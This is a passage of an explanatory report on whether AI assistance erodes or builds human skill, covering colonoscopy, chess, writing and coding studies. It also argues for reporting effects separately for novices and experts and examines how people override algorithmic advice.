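The 12 people who used the AI to understand the library averaged about 69%, close to the score of the developers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. An evaluator could test this by randomly assigning people to different ways of using the assistant. Each row covers only two to seven people, so the order of the rows means little.

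### Do experts get worse without AI?

The best-known evidence of lost skill among experts comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The centres then switched the AI on or off by date, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

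Their measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the study had started after the AI arrived, the AI would have appeared to raise detection by 2.9 points, even though the doctors had found more adenomas before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in trials of such software may come from a similar decline in the unaided group.

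The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the decline, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking for growths.

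Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation. At the two centres with the highest initial detection rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, the rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points. At the other two, they started at about 22% and fell by about 4 points and 1 point. Luck could explain why the highest rates fell most, but it is a poor explanation for the overall decline unless the researchers chose the centres for their high rates.

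The decline may also matter less for patients than it first appears, because the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that using AI had reduced clinicians' unaided skill.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

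| Doctors | Before, unaided | With AI | Afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and the experienced ones did not change significantly. Neither group's unaided detection was significantly different afterwards. But for the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

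Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using AI, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of knowledge. Testing this requires all three unaided tests, but the Polish study had none after the period of use and the Norwegian trial had none during it.

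The Norwegian trial also lacked a comparison group, which matters most for the inexperienced doctors. They took their final tests an average of about 17 months after their first, so they might have improved more if they had practised without AI. Three of the seven performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the final period.

Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging but no more conclusive. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better without it, but the study included only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result reassuring,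 though doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

### When practising with AI improves later work

Using AI does not always reduce learning. In one of the preregistered experiments in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 2,238 adults had a short lesson in professional writing. The researchers then randomly assigned them to practise improving a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it, to practise alone, or not to practise. Afterwards, everyone improved a different letter without AI.

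People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. A day later, the advantage was 0.41 standard deviations. GPT-4o graded the letters on the principles from the lesson. Human judges saw a smaller difference when they chose which of two applicants to interview, picking letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50%.

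In another of the experiments, people who only read an AI-written example improved as much as those who practised with the tool. A good letter shows the reader what clear writing looks like, but Lira and colleagues warn that examples may teach less in maths and programming, because a finished program does not show how to find its faults.

The results may also differ from those of Shen and Tamkin because practising alone taught people less. A day later, people who had practised writing cover letters alone did no better than those who had not practised at all, so the AI had little learning to displace. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers without AI seem to have learned a lot from their errors.

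The benefit did not depend on how well people wrote at the start. But the participants were adults recruited online, not professional writers, so the experiments don't show how AI would affect experts.

### Heavy use, help on request and fading help

People with the same assistant can use it very differently. In a study by Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, 132 people solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. They first worked unaided for eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, some could ask an AI for hints, which were always correct. Then everyone worked unaided again.

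The researchers matched each AI user with someone who had started with similar speed and accuracy but never asked for a hint, either by choice or because they had no AI.

| Final unaided test | Objects placed correctly, out of 6 | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 24 heavy users (hints on more than 40% of puzzles) | 4.15 | 116 s |
| Their matches | 4.99 | 78 s |
| 36 light users | 4.95 | Not significantly different from matches |
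| Their matches | 4.61 | – |

Heavy users did clearly worse than their matches, while light users did about as well as theirs or slightly better. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the difference, because tired or bored people may have both asked for more hints and learned less.

Wu and colleagues also randomly varied how much each hint revealed. People whose hints gave the positions of three objects did about as well afterwards, on average, as people without AI. Among those who had started in the top half, people given these hints correctly placed 5.19 objects per minute, compared with 4.82 for people without AI. In the bottom half, the figures were 2.63 and 3.36. This looks like AI helping stronger performers and harming weaker ones, but the researchers did not report a direct test of whether AI had widened the gap between the two halves. They tested the gap separately with and without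 AI.

In a longer experiment, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested the effect of letting chess players ask for help. They gave more than 200 players automatic tips at important moments and let some, chosen at random, also press a button for more help (INSEAD Knowledge, *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*). Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that the players had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger.

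After 12 weeks, players with a button for requesting help had improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. The button helped players perform better during training, and their requests rose from about five to 11 per game. The harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within their ability. It affected both beginners and advanced players, but those who had already been spending more time on chess were harmed less.

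Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer would have cut improvement from 64% to about 49%, which would explain just under half of the difference. Both groups had AI tips, so the experiment can't show whether either group learned less than it would have without AI.

Assistance can also teach a skill if it fades as people learn. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, 48 people steered a simulated race car while the computer controlled its speed. They drove eight runs unaided, trained for 25 runs, took a ten-minute break and drove eight more unaided. During training, one group steered alone, another had full steering assistance throughout, and a third had assistance that faded to nothing, partly in response to their scores.

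| Training | Unaided score before, out of 100 | Unaided score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43 | 68 | +25 |
| Full assistance | 39 | 63 | +24 |
| Fading assistance | 50 | 87 | +37 |

With full assistance, drivers scored about 95 by the end of training, but only 63 once the assistance was removed. An evaluator who looked only at the training scores would have picked the wrong method. The fading group started slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant, so its extra gain of about 12 points is a fairer measure of the benefit than its final lead of about 20.

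### What the follow-up periods can support

Most of this evidence concerns novices or the general public, and much of it covers less than a day.

| Study | Participants | Period of AI use | Last unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Novices with the library | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| Wu and colleagues | General public | 20 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| *Cyber Racing Coach* | Mostly students, not selected as experts | 25 runs | Ten minutes later |
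| Lira and colleagues | General public | A few minutes | One day later |
| Chess experiment | Club players, from beginners to advanced | 12 weeks | At the end of training |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experts | About three months | During the period of use |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Novices and experts, by experience | Several months | After AI use ended |

Unaided tests also need supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions only reduced this to about 25%, so the researchers switched to a platform where they could record screens. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked their online records to in-person contests that ban AI. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice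 and exclude those who use it to replace practice. The two groups could produce equally good work with AI, so only the unaided test would reveal the difference.

A small loss of skill takes a large study to detect. An evaluator needs about 810 unaided colonoscopies before the AI is introduced and 810 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%. If the study adds a comparison group whose rate stays at 28%, it needs about 1,700 colonoscopies for each group in each period, or nearly 7,000 in total. Comparing the loss among novices with the loss among experts would take still more.

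## Reporting effects by skill instead of one average

A careful trial can still mislead people if the evaluator publishes only the average effect. That average applies only to workplaces with the same mix of skill as the trial. If the evaluator publishes results by skill, each organisation can work out the average for its own staff. Such results usually can't identify which people the assistance harmed, but readers can use them to calculate limits on how many decisions it could have made worse.

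### One trial, two workplaces

In the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time, novices gained 10 points and experts lost 5. The average effect, weighted by each group's share of the decisions, is +7 points when novices make 80% of them, zero when they make a third, and −2 when they make 20%. A firm of experts that bought the assistant because a trial found an average gain of 7 points would get worse results, even if the trial was faultless.

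According to Lobentanzer, AI tools that draft doctors' notes save time mainly for doctors who were slow at writing them, while efficient doctors save very little. A hospital with mostly efficient doctors should therefore expect to save less time than a trial's average.

The weights must be shares of decisions, not of staff. If experts are 20% of the staff but make 40% of the decisions, the average effect is +4, not +7.

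Reweighting also assumes that novices and experts in the workplace respond as those in the trial did. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) notes that reweighting can correct an unrepresentative sample only if the recorded traits explain how it differs from the people of interest. If a trial attracted only experts who already liked AI, and nobody recorded their attitudes, changing the weights won't correct the bias.

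### A model results table

The table shows what an evaluator could publish. In this invented trial, 160 novices and 40 experts each judged 40 routine cases and 10 difficult ones. They answered each case alone, then again after seeing the assistant's answer. The last column describes a clinic that is considering the assistant and sends all its difficult cases to experts.

| Group and cases | Right alone | Right with assistant | Effect, in points (95% interval) | Aided decisions | Hindered decisions | Serious errors, alone → with | Share of clinic's decisions |
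|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, routine | 68% | 80% | +12 (+10 to +14) | 18% | 6% | 3% → 2% | 70% |
| Novices, difficult | 28% | 30% | +2 (−2 to +6) | 8% | 6% | 36% → 35% | 0% |
| Experts, routine | 95% | 93% | −2 (−5 to +1) | 4% | 6% | 1% → 1% | 10% |
| Experts, difficult | 70% | 53% | −17 (−23 to −11) | 4% | 21% | 15% → 24% | 20% |

Across both kinds of case, novices gained 10 points and experts lost 5, so the trial's average effect was +7. At the clinic, the effect on accuracy would be

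0.7 × 12 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 17 = +4.8 points

That is 48 more correct decisions per 1,000. But serious errors would rise from 52 to 63 per 1,000, because the clinic's experts handle the cases where mistakes do the most damage. Reporting only accuracy would make the assistant look like a clear improvement.

The evaluator could explain the table to the clinic's director like this:

> "The assistant helps your less skilled staff get about 12 more routine cases right in every 100. With it, your experts get about 17 fewer difficult cases right in every 100, and the true figure is probably between 11 and 23. We can't tell whether it affects their routine work. If everyone used it, you could expect about 48 more right answers in every 1,000 cases, but also about 11 more serious errors. We tested only 40 experts, and yours may differ from them."

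The uncertainty in the average effect also depends on the mix of novices and experts. Across all cases, the interval is about +8 to +12 for novices and −8 to −2 for experts. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the average effect in a workplace with 80% novices is +7, with an interval of about +5.5 to +8.5. In a workplace with 20% novices, it is −2, with an interval of about −4.2 to +0.2. The trial tested few experts, so it is less informative for the second workplace.

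Intervals should allow for chance differences among cases as well as people. If everyone in a trial judges the same ten difficult cases, recruiting more people won't show whether those ten are typical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends allowing for both in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images.

### Counting aided and hindered decisions

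The columns for aided and hindered decisions are the hardest to fill in reliably. The FDA describes two study designs. In a sequential design, readers judge a case alone and then immediately again with the software's output. In a cross-over design, they judge it with and without the software in separate sessions, which the FDA recommends spacing at least four weeks apart.

The sequential design makes counting simple because the evaluator can see each answer change. But readers who expect a second chance may take less care over the first answer, which would make the assistance look better than it is. They also get extra time on each case. FDA suggests withholding the software's output on a random selection of cases and telling readers whether they will see it only after their first answer, which gives them a reason to take every first answer seriously.

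The cross-over design avoids that problem but can't separate the effect of assistance from ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a reader is right 90% of the time in both sessions, but changes from right to wrong on 4% of cases and from wrong to right on another 4%, as people do when they judge a hard case twice. Even if the assistant has no effect, the evaluator will count 4% of decisions as hindered and 4% as aided, although the difference between the two counts, zero, is still correct.

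The trial design should also match how people will use the assistant. A sequential trial provides little evidence about a product that displays its advice from the start, because users of that product may never form their own opinion.

### What effects at quantiles show

Some trials have no skill test, only the scores of one group with assistance and another without it. Analysts can compare the two groups at the same rank, for example by subtracting the 90th percentile score without assistance from the 90th percentile score with it. This difference is called a *quantile effect*. Positive quantile effects at the bottom of the score distribution and negative ones at the top do not by themselves show that the assistance helped novices and harmed experts.

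That conclusion assumes that people keep their rank. Suppose that four people would score 60, 70, 80 and 90 without assistance, and that the scores with it are 65, 75, 85 and 95. Every quantile effect is +5. The same scores could come from either of these patterns:

| Person | Without | With, if ranks stay the same | With, if ranks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 (+5) | 75 (+15) |
| B | 70 | 75 (+5) | 85 (+15) |
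| C | 80 | 85 (+5) | 95 (+15) |
| D | 90 | 95 (+5) | 65 (−25) |

In the last column, the best performer lost 25 points, and no quantile effect shows it.

Fan and Park (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, give two conditions under which quantile effects match the quantiles of people's individual effects. Everyone must keep their rank, and the quantile effects must rise from the lowest scores to the highest. A crossover breaks the second condition. Even if everyone keeps their rank, the quantile effect at the 90th percentile of scores describes people whose individual effects are among the lowest.

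When an assistant narrows the gap between people, small differences in luck can reorder them, so assuming that their ranks stay the same is risky. Evaluators can use background information and repeated tests to check whether the assumption is plausible. If they test skill separately, they can compare people of similar skill directly and don't need the assumption.

Quantile effects are still useful to an organisation that cares more about the quality of the work than about who produced it. For instance, a publisher might want to know whether an assistant reduces the number of excellent manuscripts.

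They can also prove that assistance lowered some people's scores. If 10% of people would score at least 90 without assistance and only 4% do so with it, at least 6% of people must have dropped below 90. Fan and Park's general version of this calculation finds the largest such difference between the two percentages across all score cutoffs. The people who dropped would have scored at least 90 alone that day, but they weren't necessarily the most skilled, because an assistant that made everyone's work more consistent would also eliminate some lucky high scores.

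### How many decisions could the assistance have harmed?

When answers are either right or wrong, the success rates with and without assistance limit the *fraction harmed*, which here is the share of hindered decisions. Every decision belongs in one of four cells:

| | Right with assistance | Wrong with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without** | unaffected | harmed |
| **Wrong without** | helped | unaffected |

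Let *p0* be the share that is right without assistance and *p1* the share that is right with it. The top row adds up to p0 and the left column to p1. Subtracting one from the other removes the top-left cell and leaves

harmed − helped = p0 − p1

The share helped can't be negative, so the fraction harmed must be at least p0 − p1, and at least zero. It can't be more than p0, because assistance can spoil only answers that would have been right. It also can't be more than 1 − p1, because every harmed decision is wrong with assistance. Therefore

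max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

| | Right without | Right with | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Experts | 90% | 85% | 5% | 15% |

At the lower limit, the assistance spoils 5% of the experts' decisions and corrects none. At the upper limit, it spoils 15% and corrects 10%. The novices' results are consistent with no harm, but also with 30% harmed and 40% helped. The novices could therefore have suffered more harm than the experts, even though they gained on average and the experts lost.

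Kallus proves that these limits are the tightest that the two success rates allow. Recruiting more people makes the estimates of the success rates more precise but can't close the gap between the limits. In Kallus's example, a website has two versions, and half of users click whichever version they are shown. Switching versions might affect nobody, or it might make half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

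Recording a first answer can narrow the range to a single figure if people would have given the same answer without an assistant. In the model table, assistance harmed 9% of the experts' decisions and 6% of the novices', both within the limits.

Another way to narrow the range is to split the results by facts known before the trial, calculate the limits for each group, and average them. In a workforce with 80% novices, the pooled success rates are 66% without assistance and 73% with it. Assistance could therefore have harmed anywhere from 0% to 27% of decisions, so the pooled results can't show whether it harmed any. Splitting by skill raises the lower limit to 1%, because experts make a fifth of the decisions and assistance harmed at least 5% of theirs.

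Splitting the results further doesn't always narrow the range. When the model table's results are also split by difficulty, the novices' upper limit falls from 30% to about 22%, but the experts' range stays at 5% to 15%. The lower limit rises only if some groups gain and others lose. The upper limit falls only if p0 and p1 add up to less than 100% in some groups and more than 100% in others.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms, and measured whether they found a job within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The lower limit on the fraction harmed was zero without background information, but using facts recorded about each person before the experiment raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling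 error. The change must therefore have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found.

Small groups can also produce false evidence of harm. Suppose an assistant has no effect, but an analyst divides the participants into many groups so small that their measured effects vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the analyst counts each apparent gain as zero and averages across the groups, the lower limit on the fraction harmed is about 2%, even though the true fraction might be zero. Kallus's method guards against this with a form of split sampling. In a randomised trial, poor predictions of which groups lose make the limits wider but don't invalidate them.

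When each person makes many decisions, these limits apply to decisions rather than people. If assistance harms 5% of experts' decisions, it could be harming one in 20 of every expert's decisions, or half the decisions of a tenth of the experts. These cases would need different remedies, so the evaluator should also report how much the effect varies between people.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

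Medical guidelines already cover much of what the model table contains, but researchers can follow them without reporting effects by skill. DECIDE-AI is a checklist for the first small studies of AI advice in live patient care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* uses it to score studies of AI for an eye disease. Its items include:

- who the intended users are, and the characteristics of those who took part
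- differences in the main results between subgroups chosen in advance
- cases where users changed their minds because of the AI's recommendation

However, the subgroups don't have to include levels of user skill. The checklist also requires results from a comparison group only if the study had one, so a study can satisfy the checklist without measuring the effect of assistance.

CONSORT-AI is a separate guideline for randomised trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it covers how people interact with the AI, the skills they need and an analysis of errors. Knowing what skills a product requires is useful, but it doesn't show whether more skilled people gain less from the product.

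FDA's 2022 guidance recommends choosing readers who represent the product's intended users and describing their qualifications and experience. It also warns that a few readers with similar training may not represent everyone who will use the software. But its examples of factors for reporting results separately are the type, size and location of the abnormality, the imaging equipment and the patient's other diseases, not reader skill. A company could therefore follow the guidance and report an average gain of 7 points without mentioning that experts did worse.

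The guidance also advises against adding cases to the main test based on how the software performs on them, which is another reason to keep the cases the AI gets wrong in a separate set. FDA does allow companies to add cases that are difficult for clinicians.

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, comes closer to what is needed. FDA notes that a good overall result can hide poor performance in some subgroups, and lists the "skill level of the user when relevant" among the factors for subgroup analysis. FDA also suggests asking whether users do at least as well with the device as without it. An evaluator could ask this separately for novices and experts.

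However, the draft calls for enough data to test a subgroup statistically only if a company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, it calls only for "reasonable numbers of patients". When the subgroup is expert readers, the number of readers matters too.

Both documents contain recommendations, not binding rules. The FDA's agenda for the 2027 fiscal year puts the final version of the 2025 draft on its B-list of lower-priority guidance (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before they go on sale (FDA, 2026). A requirement to report effects by user skill would be a sensible proposal.

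### When a gain is the hazard

AI developers also separate novices from experts when they assess whether their models could help people cause serious harm. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, has one threshold for models that would give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and a higher one for models that would enable experts to create new threats.

In a misuse study, a positive effect means more danger. An average can hide that danger if most participants are experts who already do well without the model. In this invented example, experts make up 80% of the participants:

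| | Success without the model | Success with it | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 15% | +10 |
| Experts | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| Average | 65% | 68.6% | +3.6 |

The average effect of 3.6 points hides the fact that the novices' success rate tripled. If far more novices than experts might misuse the model, the novices' result matters most. A loss among experts would not make that result less worrying, so an average of zero would be falsely reassuring if novices gained while experts lost.

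The share of people who succeed only because of the model has limits similar to those on the fraction harmed. It is at least p1 − p0 and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. For the novices, it is between 10% and 15%.

Developers should report the effect, the absolute success rates and the number of people for each skill group. They should also define "novice". A biology student and someone with no scientific training may both be novices compared with a professional, but a result for one may not apply to the other.

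### Objections to reporting by skill

The risk of false alarms from testing many subgroups is the most common objection to reporting effects by skill, but it is a weak reason to leave out the one comparison between novices and experts that a trial was designed to make. If an assistant has no effect and an analyst tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant. It therefore makes sense to limit the number of comparisons and choose them in advance. The FDA similarly requires a planned statistical adjustment when a company makes claims about several subsets.

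Expert groups are often small, so readers may take a noisy estimate too seriously. But publishing only the average would hide the fact that nobody knows how the assistant affects experts. The evaluator should say that the trial included too few experts to determine this, and should avoid calling the assistant safe for them.

Managers who have to make one choice for everyone need only the average if their staff have the same mix of skill and cases as the trial, and if the average reflects how serious different errors are. But that mix can change, especially if the assistant leads the organisation to hire more novices. Results by skill would let managers recalculate the average without running another trial.

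The most important objection to reporting effects by skill is that employers could use the results against workers. The reporting requires testing people's skill, and an employer might use the scores to decide whom to dismiss or pay less. Workers who fear this may refuse to take part or deliberately do badly on the unaided test, which would also spoil the trial.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping individual scores away from managers, publishing only group results and agreeing with workers beforehand on how the employer may use the results. Very small groups need extra care. If a company publishes an average test score of 84 for six experts, then publishes a revised average of 86 after one leaves and their score is removed, anyone can work out that the person who left scored 74.

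Withholding results by skill level can hurt workers too. If an employer requires all its workers to use an assistant that makes the best of them perform worse, and publishes only a positive average, those workers may get the blame for the decline. Results by skill level would give them evidence that the assistant caused it.

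## Testing whether an override protects skilled users

An evaluator has to test whether experts with an override do at least as well as experts with no assistance. An override is any control that lets the user reject, change or switch off the assistance, so novices can keep the help and experts can ignore it when it is wrong. But the programmers and radiologists in the main trials were free to ignore the AI, and some of them still did worse with it. Results from field studies are mixed. Child-welfare workers caught many of a faulty system's mistakes, while most judges in another study would have done better to follow the algorithm.

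### Why an override ought to work

An expert who is free to reject bad help should do no worse than they would alone, because they can always do the task in their usual way. In the accuracy formula, an expert who never accepts wrong advice has no hindered decisions, so every correction they accept is a gain. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time alone and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the expert accepts half of the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 94%. Agarwal and colleagues make the more general point that extra information can't hurt a decision-maker who weighs it correctly.

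An override also saves an organisation from having to work out who its experts are, because each user decides case by case.

The argument assumes that the expert:

- notices when the help is wrong
- can tell wrong help from right help, and so doesn't reject both
- can reject it cheaply and in time
- faces no penalty for rejecting it
- was not already influenced or delayed by seeing it

METR's first trial shows that letting skilled users reject the AI's suggestions is not enough to protect them. The developers rejected more than half of the suggestions and still took longer. They believed that AI had sped them up, so they had no reason to switch it off. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's even when this made them less accurate.

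### Child-welfare workers who resisted faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report's risk from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker could skip it only with a supervisor's approval.

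For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs to its scores. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been, so they could compare how workers treated correct and faulty ones. Their data cover 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers took the tool seriously but did not follow it blindly. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. They investigated 66% of all the reports that carried the label but 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they were more likely to override the label when it was wrong.

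They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the reports they investigated that had been scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this success. The workers could still see the original records, which were often correct when the score was wrong, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Workers who start with the tool may not develop the same ability. The readers in the mammography studies had less information when the software failed to mark a cancer, because they had only the scan and there was no mark to reject.

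The study can't show whether the tool harmed the best workers, because it didn't compare workers by skill. The 57% also isn't the rate at which workers accepted wrong advice. Some workers would have investigated those reports without any label, and a report can deserve investigation for reasons the score leaves out.

### Judges and managers who rejected good advice

Bail judges were much less successful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

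The researchers measured how often released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again. They compared each judge's rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so a more lenient judge would not look less accurate. Because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers estimated this by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone. This was reasonable because judges received cases almost at random through the court's shifts.

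Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, so neither measure would have identified them. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

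These results compare judges who had the algorithm with the algorithm alone, not with judges who had no algorithm. A judge whose overrides made their decisions less accurate than the algorithm's could still have done better than they would have without it. The study is therefore strong evidence that many professionals can't tell bad advice from good, but it doesn't show that the algorithm harmed any of them.

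*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whoever they wanted. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool was not hired.

The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the firms introduced the test. The firms wanted people who would stay, because half of all new workers left within about three months. Managers whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The estimates imply that introducing the test lengthened workers' stays by about 26% at workplaces with an average rate of exceptions, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

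Hoffman and colleagues checked whether those managers had weaker green applicants to choose from. They looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Those rated green or yellow stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The researchers also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because nobody assigned managers more or less discretion. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where better-rated applicants turned down the job. They did not measure how well each manager chose staff without the test, so the study can't show whether overrides served skilled managers better than unskilled ones.

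### Why the number of overrides says little

Hospitals have collected more data on overrides than most other workplaces, because their software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings (interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Only five studies examined what happened to patients.

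A high override rate can mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are useless. Suppose clinicians overrode 800 of 1,000 alerts. If those 800 were the only false alarms, every decision was right. If instead there were 500 false alarms and 500 true alerts, and clinicians overrode 400 of each, they were not distinguishing between them. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that an override is not in itself a sign of fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

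Comparing override rates between groups of users can mislead for a similar reason. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. But 845 of the 882 overrides involved patients who had taken such a drug before, so the gap may be due more to differences between the patients than between the clinicians. A gap between experts and novices could have the same cause, because they often see different patients.

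False alarms can also make people less able to notice real ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and dismiss one that could have prevented harm.

### What it costs to say no

An override doesn't recover the time an expert spends finding out that the output is bad. In the earlier example, an expert who could do the task alone in 40 minutes spends 30 on prompting and checking, so discarding the output and starting again takes 70 minutes. To take no longer on average than working alone, the expert would need 75% of the outputs to be usable without repair. In a skid, a driver may have no time to reject the assistance.

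Deciding when to override advice also takes effort. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the series went on, even though all of it was sound. The researchers attribute this to the accumulating burden of comparing the advice with the participants' own judgement, which was lighter when the AI sometimes withheld advice. The self-rated experts may not have been more skilled than the others. Still, rejecting all advice is an easy way to save effort, and users who do so lose the benefit of the good advice.

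Fear of blame may also discourage skilled users from overriding a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even though the algorithm's predictions had not changed. In another version of the paper, Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a decision turns out badly, so a judge who overrides it would lose that protection.

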